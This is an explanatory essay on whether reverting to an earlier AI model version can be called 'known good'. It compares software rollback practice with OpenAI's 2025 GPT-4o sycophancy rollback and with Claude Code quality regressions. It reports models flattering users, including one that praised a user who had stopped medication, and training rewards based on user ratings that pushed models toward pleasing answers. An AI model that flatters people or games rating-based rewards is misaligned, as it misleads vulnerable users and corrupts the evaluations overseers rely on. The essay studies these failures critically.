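# Certifying an Earlier AI Model Version as Known Good

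## What is being claimed when an earlier version is called known good?

Companies that offer chat assistants built on large language models replace those models several times a year. Sometimes the new model behaves worse than the old one, for example by flattering users or refusing harmless requests that the old model answered. Someone at the company then proposes restoring the previous version. This is appealing because the engineers still have that version and know how to run it, and many people were recently using it without an outcry. Engineers call such a version "known good".

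The phrase "known good" comes from computer maintenance, where it had a narrow and fairly exact meaning. People who apply it to an AI model often claim more than their evidence supports. If the old version has a serious fault, restoring it replaces one harm with another, and the company may stop looking for problems because it believes it has fixed them.

### How a deployed model is updated

Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of it. How the network responds to an input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty update to its GPT-4o model, describes the next steps. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans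 or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, they prompt the model, score its responses with several reward signals, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the responses, and whether the responses follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. How much each signal counts affects the model's final behaviour. OpenAI admits that finding the right set of signals is difficult because each one "has its quirks".

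An update of this kind usually combines several changes. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning described above), and the developers often tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then merged them into one candidate for launch. The merged candidate can behave in ways that none of the adjustments produced alone. OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 update was that changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but together may have tipped the model into sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

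Nobody can repair such an update the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code, because the effects of its ingredients are combined in one set of weights. Training a new candidate without the suspect ingredient takes time, and the developers may not yet know which ingredient to suspect. Going back to the previous weights is faster because they already exist.

Those previous weights went through a review when they were new. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran each candidate model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. The candidate also had to score above a set bar on safety evaluations. A small number of users then received it so that the company could compare their ratings and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users; OpenAI used its measures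 of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress. A version released a year earlier had passed whatever checks were in force then, which may have been different.

### The version and the service around it

A model version here means a fixed set of weights. Users use the weights through a service that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message), settings, filters and tools. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for engineers who study system failure, defines a service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. By that definition, a company can change the service without changing the version, so restoring an old version may not restore the old service.

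An episode at OpenAI shows how far a model version's behavior can differ from that of the service built on it. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could select, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". When staff later found the same habit in GPT-5.5 inside Codex, the company's coding agent, they added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to hold back. This largely removed the creatures from the service, but the model version itself still had the habit. OpenAI also published a short command that let users remove the instruction and bring the goblins back.

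An update is any change to the version or settings that users are served, including one that undoes an earlier update.

### Regressions, latent flaws, rollback and containment

A regression is a respect in which a newer version behaves worse than the one before it. Finding one does not establish how good the older version was. A latent flaw is present in a version but has not yet been noticed. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish active faults, which are causing errors, from dormant ones, which are not. A dormant fault is easy to confuse with a latent flaw, but it does no damage until something triggers it, whereas a latent flaw may have been misleading users for months without any of them recognising or reporting the problem.

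ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was a mild latent flaw. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The company says the habit may have started earlier. It did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became much more conspicuous with GPT-5.4. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored answers with creature words above comparable answers without them. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, and developers reuse model-written answers as fine-tuning data, which makes those words more common still. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the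 cause.

Reverting from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would not have removed the model's habit of mentioning goblins, because GPT-5.4 had it too. GPT-5.1 also had it, to a lesser degree, and OpenAI's account leaves unclear how much further back a clean version lay. A harmful habit could spread through successive models in the same way. For example, a reward signal could slightly favour false reassurance, which is harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

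Rollback, or reverting, means putting an earlier version or earlier settings back into service. In an older computing sense, described by Avižienis and colleagues, rollback means returning a system to a saved state after an error and continuing with its design unchanged. They note that this works for "elusive" design faults, whose triggering conditions are rare and hard to reproduce, so a second attempt will probably succeed. It does not work for "solid" faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Those require a second implementation with a separate design. Reverting a model can remove even a solid fault, because it brings back different weights. But the older version is hardly a separate design, since it usually shares a base model and much of its training data with the version it replaces. A fault that comes from the shared part will still be there.

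Containment, a term from computer security, limits harm now, before anyone understands or repairs the cause. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), separates containment from eradication and recovery. Containment stops an incident from spreading, eradication removes things such as malware and the weaknesses an attacker exploited, and recovery brings systems back to normal operation. Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, which might be hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one.

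In this scheme, a model rollback is a recovery step used for containment. It returns users to something that looks like normal service, but its purpose is to stop the new version from doing further harm. The guidance for recovery is stricter than for containment. Responders should check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and should address the root cause before putting a restored system back into production. A company that reverts a model within a day or two will rarely have done either. That is defensible for a stopgap, but much less so if the rollback quietly becomes permanent.

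### Where "last known good" comes from

Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft's 1996 business operating system, used a definition of "known good" that a machine could apply. The system kept its configuration, including the list of drivers and services to load, in a control set. According to Microsoft's *What Happens When You Start Your Computer*, the system made an untouched copy of the current control set at every start. If a user then logged on successfully, it saved that copy as LastKnownGood. If a new driver or a mistaken setting later kept the computer from starting, the user could press a key to start from the saved copy.

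"Good" therefore meant that somebody had once been able to log on to the machine. A driver that began to corrupt files an hour later would have passed. Microsoft acknowledged that the option helped only with incorrect configurations, not with corrupted or missing files. Using it also erased any configuration changes made after the saved copy. The test was still fair for its purpose, which was to guard against a computer that would not start, because a successful logon is direct evidence that a configuration starts.

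Backups needed a more demanding test, because malicious software may damage files days before anyone notices, while the backup system keeps copying the damaged files. *Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to recovering from ransomware and similar attacks, describes one case in which a program deletes numbers and common words from text files, and another in which a program encrypts a user's documents. In both cases, if the newest backup was taken after the attack, it contains the damage, and administrators have to work out which earlier one to restore. They use monitoring software that records when each file changed and which user and program changed it, and they compare these records with the system's logs. The last known good copy is the last one made before the damage.

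This method assumes that somebody has already detected an attack, which McBride and colleagues list among their premises. It also assumes that the damage began at a particular time. Before the attack, the files were as their owners had left them, so any earlier copy will serve. A language model has no such baseline, because every version in the series came out of the same imperfect kind of training and its weights were never in a correct state. Going back to an earlier version may therefore only bring back an older set of faults.

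### Three claims in one phrase

A person who calls an earlier model version known good may be claiming that it is the same version that ran before (identity), that it lacks the regression just discovered (absence of the regression), or that it has no other flaw that would make it unfit for the use in question (acceptability).

An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A pharmacy chain offers customers a chat assistant. In March it moves from version A to version B, and within days B is agreeing with customers who propose to take a double dose after missing one. The engineers bring back A. They compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file that holds the weights, and it matches the one they recorded in January. They replay the 300 conversations in which B gave the bad advice, several times each because the model's answers vary from run to run,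 and A corrects the customer every time. In June a pharmacist discovers that A has been recommending adult doses for small children since January when parents write in Portuguese. The fault came from fine-tuning data that A and B share. Nobody had tested the assistant in Portuguese, and the parents had no reason to doubt its answers.

The engineers did nothing wrong in the checks they ran in March. The checksum established the model's identity, and the replayed conversations were strong evidence that the regression was absent, but neither check provided evidence about how the model handled Portuguese.

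The claims also differ in how hard they are to support. A company with good records can settle the version's identity in minutes. It can test the claim about the regression using the conversations that went wrong, which show what to look for. Acceptability is harder to support because it covers every serious flaw the version might have, including kinds nobody has thought of. The incident provides no test for these other flaws, and it may draw attention away from them because staff are busy with the fault they have just found.

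### Better than the current version, or acceptable

The engineers were still right to restore A that night. B had the Portuguese fault as well, so customers went from two dangerous faults to one. That made A better than B, but not acceptable in a pharmacy, where one such fault can injure a child.

Calling an earlier version "better" requires only a comparison with a later one, often in a single respect. In 2025, for example, OpenAI told users that the restored GPT-4o gave "more balanced responses". Even such a limited claim can mislead, because an update that introduces one fault may have fixed several others, and reverting the update brings those older faults back.

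"Acceptable" needs a standard that does not depend on the other version. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and its specification has to state the acceptable frequency and severity for a given environment of use. Version A might be acceptable for helping with crossword puzzles, for example. Someone has to name the use and set the threshold before the question can be answered, and during an incident nobody may have the time or authority to do so. Avižienis and colleagues also define trust as accepted dependence, and remark that the acceptance can be "only implicit, even unthinking", as it easily becomes in a hurried rollback.

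A company that only has to choose between two versions can run the better one, but if neither may be acceptable, it also has to consider running neither. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in deployed AI models, allows for this. Its strongest measures begin with removing the current model from the market, and the removal can extend to one or more previous versions when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. A company can rule out running neither version only if it has evidence about the earlier version itself. If calling that version known good is to support a decision to revert, it has to mean that such evidence exists and that the company can state what it is and which use it covers.

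## How do canary releases and staged rollouts make rollback safe for ordinary software, and where do they fail?

Companies that run large software services plan each release assuming they may have to undo it. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that releases have caused so many outages at Google that its reliability engineers now assume every new one may contain a bug. Some bugs appear only in production, however good the testing, so the engineers first give the new version to a few users while the old version continues to serve everyone else. This is a good way to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it is much less useful for judging whether the old one is acceptable.

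### A canary release, step by step

In a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas, engineers put a change into part of a service for a limited time and evaluate it there. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on service reliability, calls that part the canary and the rest of the service the control.

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Google's worked example is a small web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If the company released that version everywhere and couldn't roll it back, a fifth of all requests would fail until somebody found the defect and released a patch. If the new version receives only 5% of requests, 1% of all requests fail.

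The small share also makes the fault harder to see. An overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, so the engineers have to record errors separately for each version. Google advises ranking possible metrics by how well they reflect problems users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For the example service, the best metrics are error codes and response times. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users, and staff soon ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms.

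Next, the engineers compare the canary with the control over the same period. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is riskier because usage varies by day of the week, so any difference may have nothing to do with the release. The period should include busy hours, since some faults appear only under heavy load, and be long enough to cover the variety of user requests. The engineers, or an automatic rule, widen the release if the canary's error rate is similar to the control's and send all the traffic back to the old version if it is too far off.

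A staged rollout repeats this check as the release spreads. Google suggests looking for crashes and failed requests in a very small first stage, then using larger groups to judge subtler measures. Amazon often starts with a single machine, then moves through isolated portions of the service, according to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*. Teams may add a soak period between stages, running the release unchanged for a set time so that slow faults can appear.

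According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. That is a large benefit for a fairly simple procedure, but by the same estimate, three quarters of incidents need some other safeguard.

### How many conversations a canary needs

A failure rate of 20% stands out within a few dozen requests. A company that runs a chat assistant may care about much smaller changes, such as a rise in the share of conversations that end in a complaint from 1.0% to 1.1%. The usual rule of thumb for the number of conversations needed in each group is

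n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the complaint rate and δ is the smallest change that the company wants to detect. The rule accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions do not differ, and gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

The 16 comes from those two choices. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the observed rates in two groups of n conversations has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. To meet both targets, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of that difference (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection rate). Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which people round up to 16.

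For the rise in complaints, p is about 1.05%, the midpoint of the two rates, and δ is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.0104 and δ² is 0.000001, so each group needs roughly 165,000 conversations. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take only about 2,400 per group. Rare harms are much harder to measure. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations and an update doubles the rate, each group needs about 2.4 million conversations.

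These figures assume two groups of equal size, which exposes half the users to the new version and loses most of a canary's protection. With a 5% canary, the canary needs about 87,000 conversations to detect the rise in complaints, while the control handles nineteen times as many, for a total of about 1.75 million. A popular assistant may handle that many in a day. The pharmacy assistant described earlier, at 2,000 conversations a day, would need more than two years.

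Watching several metrics raises the required sample size again. If a company tracks twelve metrics that vary independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the twelve brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but increases the sample from roughly 165,000 to about 285,000 in each group. The rule also treats every conversation as independent, and several conversations with the same user are not, so the required sample is usually even larger.

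### Flaws that both versions share

A larger sample does not help a canary release detect a flaw that both versions have. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice in a share *a* of its conversations and the new version in a share *b*. The canary estimates *b* − *a*. If both rates are 3%, the expected difference is zero at any sample size.

In the pharmacy example, a perfectly run canary of B would have missed the Portuguese dosing fault, because it would have used A as the standard for judging B.

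Google describes a related problem in ordinary software, where the canary and the control often share databases, networks and other machinery. Both can get worse together while the comparison between them looks normal. Google advises also using absolute measures, such as a target for the share of requests that must succeed. Success is easy to measure when a failed request produces an error code, but when a chat assistant gives a wrong dose, the server logs a successful reply and the customer may not complain. Somebody has to grade a sample of the assistant's answers against a written standard, in each language that customers use, to get an absolute measure.

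Without a fixed standard, a service can also get worse slowly. Suppose each of ten successive updates adds 0.02 percentage points to the complaint rate and goes through a canary with 165,000 conversations per group. Each update has a better than 90% chance of passing. If all ten pass, complaints will have risen from 1.0% to 1.2%. The same canary would almost certainly have caught that rise if a single update had caused it. Every version, including the one the company would roll back to, will have passed its canary.

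### What makes it safe to go back

Rollback still works well for ordinary software, partly because many faults, such as crashes, failed requests and slow replies, often appear within minutes or hours. The old version is then still running beside the new one, so engineers can see that it handles current traffic. That is much stronger evidence than a record of how it behaved in the past, which is all they have if a fault takes three months to notice.

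Engineers also need to know exactly which version they are restoring. Google recommends reproducible builds, in which the same source code and other inputs always produce the same program. It also recommends small releases with self-contained changes, which are easier to undo. An AI company that has kept the old weights has an exact copy of the old version, which serves the same purpose as a reproducible build. But it can rarely keep releases small and self-contained, because a model update usually combines many changes.

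The new version must also leave nothing behind that the old one cannot handle. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* covers this requirement. It assumes that both versions work as expected, so it addresses only whether the move between them is safe. A company could follow it perfectly and still roll back to a version with a serious flaw.

AWS has found that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read those files, so rolling back causes a new outage. Even changing one number can cause a failure. If the old version closes a connection unless it receives a signal every five seconds, and the new version sends one every ten, servers still running the old version will disconnect from those running the new one.

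Amazon makes such a change in two releases. After the first, every server can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one. After the second, the servers write the new format. Engineers can undo either release by itself, but they cannot undo both, because the original software cannot read the new files. They therefore leave a soak period (AWS calls it a bake period) between the two releases, usually a few days, to make sure they will not need the original version again.

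They also test the rollback itself. In a test environment that resembles the real service, they install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then put the old version back. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. Amazon learned that the resemblance matters when a faulty change passed its tests because each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

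The team behind DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, deliberately rolls the software back and then tests it again. They do this because the rolled-back state "might be different from the initial state of the software" (team's paper, quoted in Willison, 2022).

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a faulty software release, and its attempt to roll the release back made the damage worse. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

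The software at fault was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and did not retest the function. The fault did no harm for seven years because Power Peg never ran.

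In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme due to open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed it in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. The stages could not reveal the mistake or serve as a canary release, because the customer orders that the code was written for began only when the programme opened.

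When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router sent out millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Its staff searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flagged orders that kept arriving started Power Peg on those servers too.

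The code that Knight restored would have passed most informal tests of "known good", since it had been on those servers until the previous week and the firm had traded with it for years. But it had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag, and after the rollback, incoming orders still carried it. A comparison between servers would have favored the new version, because the servers running it were the healthy ones.

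The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. Staff could also have averted them by paying attention to 97 automatic emails, sent to them before the market opened, which contained the words "Power Peg disabled". The SEC also found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the erroneous orders without anyone having to work out which version was sound.

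Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

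### Backups that already contain the intruder

Knight knew which code it was restoring. After a break-in, administrators may not know what is in the copy they restore, because the intruder may have arrived before they made it. They need a backup from before the attack, so they have to work out when it began. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, a NIST publication (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), describes a fictional data theft in which investigators do this using the times of recorded events. If they get the date wrong, administrators can put the intruder's software back into service.

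That date may be a long way back. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and the figure reached nearly 400 days in cases involving a hidden program called BRICKSTORM. Companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. A company that keeps two weeks of backups would have none from before the intrusion in about half of Mandiant's cases. In a 400-day case, a company might have an older backup but no logs from that time to check it against.

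Checks on the backup itself offer only partial protection. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2022), a NIST project plan for manufacturers, cautions that the "last known good state" may contain vulnerabilities and that a backup may contain malware that has not yet become active. TechTarget, a trade publisher, notes that such a backup can pass an integrity check. The check confirms only that the file has not changed since it was saved, and the malware was already in it by then.

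NIST's draft guide from the same project, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), recommends keeping known-good backups in immutable storage, where nobody can alter them. This is a sensible defence against ransomware gangs, which Kutscher found were deliberately attacking backup systems in 2025, but it also preserves any contamination already in a backup.

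Even a backup made before a break-in usually contains the weakness that let the intruder in, so Bartock and colleagues have the recovery team check rebuilt servers for that weakness before returning them to service.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Some attackers deliberately reintroduce old weaknesses. Software publishers sign their releases cryptographically so that a user's computer can confirm that a file came from the publisher unaltered. The signature on an old release stays valid even after the publisher has found a security hole in it and issued a fix. In a downgrade attack, which The Update Framework's *Security* calls a rollback attack, someone offers the user's computer an old release in place of the current one. If the computer can't tell that the release is obsolete, it installs genuine software with a known hole.

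The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, refuses any file older than those the computer has already seen. A freeze attack gets around that rule because the attacker keeps presenting the files the computer already has, so the user never learns that a repair exists. Under the framework, trust should therefore also expire if nobody renews it.

These checks are easy to get wrong. According to *CVE-2022-29173*, a public notice copied by Enginsight, one program built on the framework, go-tuf, implemented them incorrectly, so an attacker could make it install older software with known vulnerabilities.

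The same defence also affects publishers who have an honest reason to go back. If the newest release is faulty, the publisher cannot rely on the old release's original signed statement, because users' computers will reject it as out of date. The publisher has to sign a new statement that the old code is the current release again. Someone then has to decide whether to vouch for that code today, given any security holes found since it first went out.

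## What happened when AI companies reverted model updates?

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and restored an earlier version for roughly 500 million weekly users. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and *New York Times* reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about ChatGPT's effects on users that year.

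### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's engineers had prepared many candidates for this update, each trained slightly differently. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests of these on small groups of users. The candidate that staff called HH did best, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

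OpenAI said HH's results on fixed sets of questions also looked good. But people who had spent time talking to it had doubts. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated terms.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI knew before the launch which fault to look for.

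OpenAI had no test that could confirm a few employees' impressions of the update. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the launch process did not measure sycophancy, even though the Model Spec told the company's models to avoid it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on good metrics over their colleagues' impressions, which the company later admitted was "the wrong call".

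The A/B tests could not have settled the matter, because sycophancy improved their results. OpenAI judged them partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also added a training reward based on the same kind of rating, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Training had pushed HH towards answers that people rate highly, and the A/B test then measured how highly people rated its answers. A larger test would only have strengthened the apparent case for HH. The sample sizes calculated earlier for a canary release assume that a worse version gets a worse score, which was not true here.

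OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several dangerous answers. In one exchange, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

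OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the weights. Fortune (2025) printed the old and new wording, which a hacker had extracted. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their mood. The new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said publicly that the original prompt had caused unintended effects, so the new wording may have removed part of the cause as well as suppressing the behavior. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm but gives no figures.

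On Monday 28 April the company started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because its engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Users therefore had some form of the update for up to five days, and for about three of those days the company did nothing to limit its effects.

### The version that OpenAI restored

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, described the removed update as overly flattering and told users that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Most readers would have concluded that the update had introduced the fault and that reverting it had fixed the problem.

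On 27 April, before the rollback began, Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the version OpenAI restored, a late March update called GG, was itself one of the sycophantic updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

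OpenAI's description may still have been accurate, since it only compared GG with HH. OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so outsiders could not tell how large the improvement was or how much of the problem remained. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was testing further fixes and would change its training methods and prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, so it did not present the rollback as a complete repair.

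GG had been in service for about four weeks when HH replaced it, so it was presumably the baseline in HH's A/B tests. If so, those tests could not have revealed any flattery that the two versions shared.

OpenAI had some evidence of trouble before the rollback. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails had alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. GG came out only towards the end of that month, so some of these people may have been using the version before it, and reverting to that earlier version might not have been enough either.

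Hill and Valentino-DeVries uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not sort these cases by model version, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But they describe people returning to the chatbot for hours a day through the spring and summer, and HH was in general use for less than a week of that time. GG then became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day.

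OpenAI had reasons to keep GG, the restored version. The worst version was gone, and a still older one would have been weaker at tasks that many people relied on and might have had flaws OpenAI didn't know about. GG's gains over older versions helped a student who wanted help with calculus but not someone asking ChatGPT whether to stop taking a medicine, and both got the same default model. OpenAI could have informed the second person's family or doctor by saying in its statement that GG was also too agreeable. Altman's post came close to saying this, but neither of the company's two accounts repeated it.

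Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November, which would mean the rollback also undid the March update. The employees' account is more convincing, because OpenAI wrote of returning to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and the November version would not be the previous one if another had come out in March. But OpenAI didn't give the version's name or date in either of its accounts, so users had no simple way to check.

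It also did not say whether Sunday's new system prompt stayed in place after the rollback. If it did, people were using the March weights with an April prompt, a combination that had not been in general use before.

### What anyone tested after the rollback

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. GG had returned to service a few days earlier, so it came back without passing a launch test for the fault that caused the rollback.

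Journalists asked ChatGPT a few questions. A CNN reporter (2025), for example, asked whether it thought she was a god. It said the idea might be worth exploring metaphorically, but that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. The answer was sensible enough, but a single reply is very weak evidence. Many of the worst conversations had also lasted for hours, and a fault that develops over a long conversation may not appear in the first reply.

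Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should obviously have tested for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the restored service was any better. These questions are separate because a sycophancy test can miss the kind that users are encountering, in which case a good score for the restored version would be falsely reassuring.

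The Model Spec says that the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, which suggests one way to build a test. Testers can ask questions neutrally, ask them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. OpenAI could have run this test on HH, GG and the version before GG, compared the rates, and set a limit that any version had to meet before it went back into service.

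Georgetown Law's brief cites two sets of test questions on sycophancy that were already public, one of them from Anthropic. It also describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which developers train to predict which answers people will like and then use to score a chatbot's responses. The study used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The models often scored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception higher than a more accurate one that corrected it. OpenAI ran into much the same problem when it gave more weight to users' ratings.

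A model can pass a test on misconceptions, such as how mountains form, and still encourage a user who believes he has a divine mission, because that user is looking for support and may not have asked a factual question. Testers would also need longer, invented conversations with people in distress, and clinicians to judge the replies.

According to Georgetown Law's brief, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes by the end of July 2025 and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. One question in the brief is what testing the company did to confirm that the fixes worked. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, had told Fortune that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes in how developers build and train models.

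Users' impressions were not a reliable way to tell the versions apart. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users compare releases over time. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account. This person may have been using GG in early April, or may have misremembered. ChatGPT offered all these versions under the name GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that its release notes said too little about what had changed.

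### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic spent much of March and April 2026 investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. None of these changes altered a model's weights, so restoring older weights would not have fixed the problems.

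The first concerned reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium had given slightly less intelligent results much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April Anthropic raised it again.

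Anthropic's tests had correctly shown the direction of this change, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Reverting also had a drawback, because it returned users to the setting under which the long waits had occurred. Anthropic chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7, which came out later in April.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the code cleared old reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made some users reach their usage limits faster.

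This code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had also used it for a period. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the code on 10 April.

Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write at length, so the company added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regression. After further complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, the length limits had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7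 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

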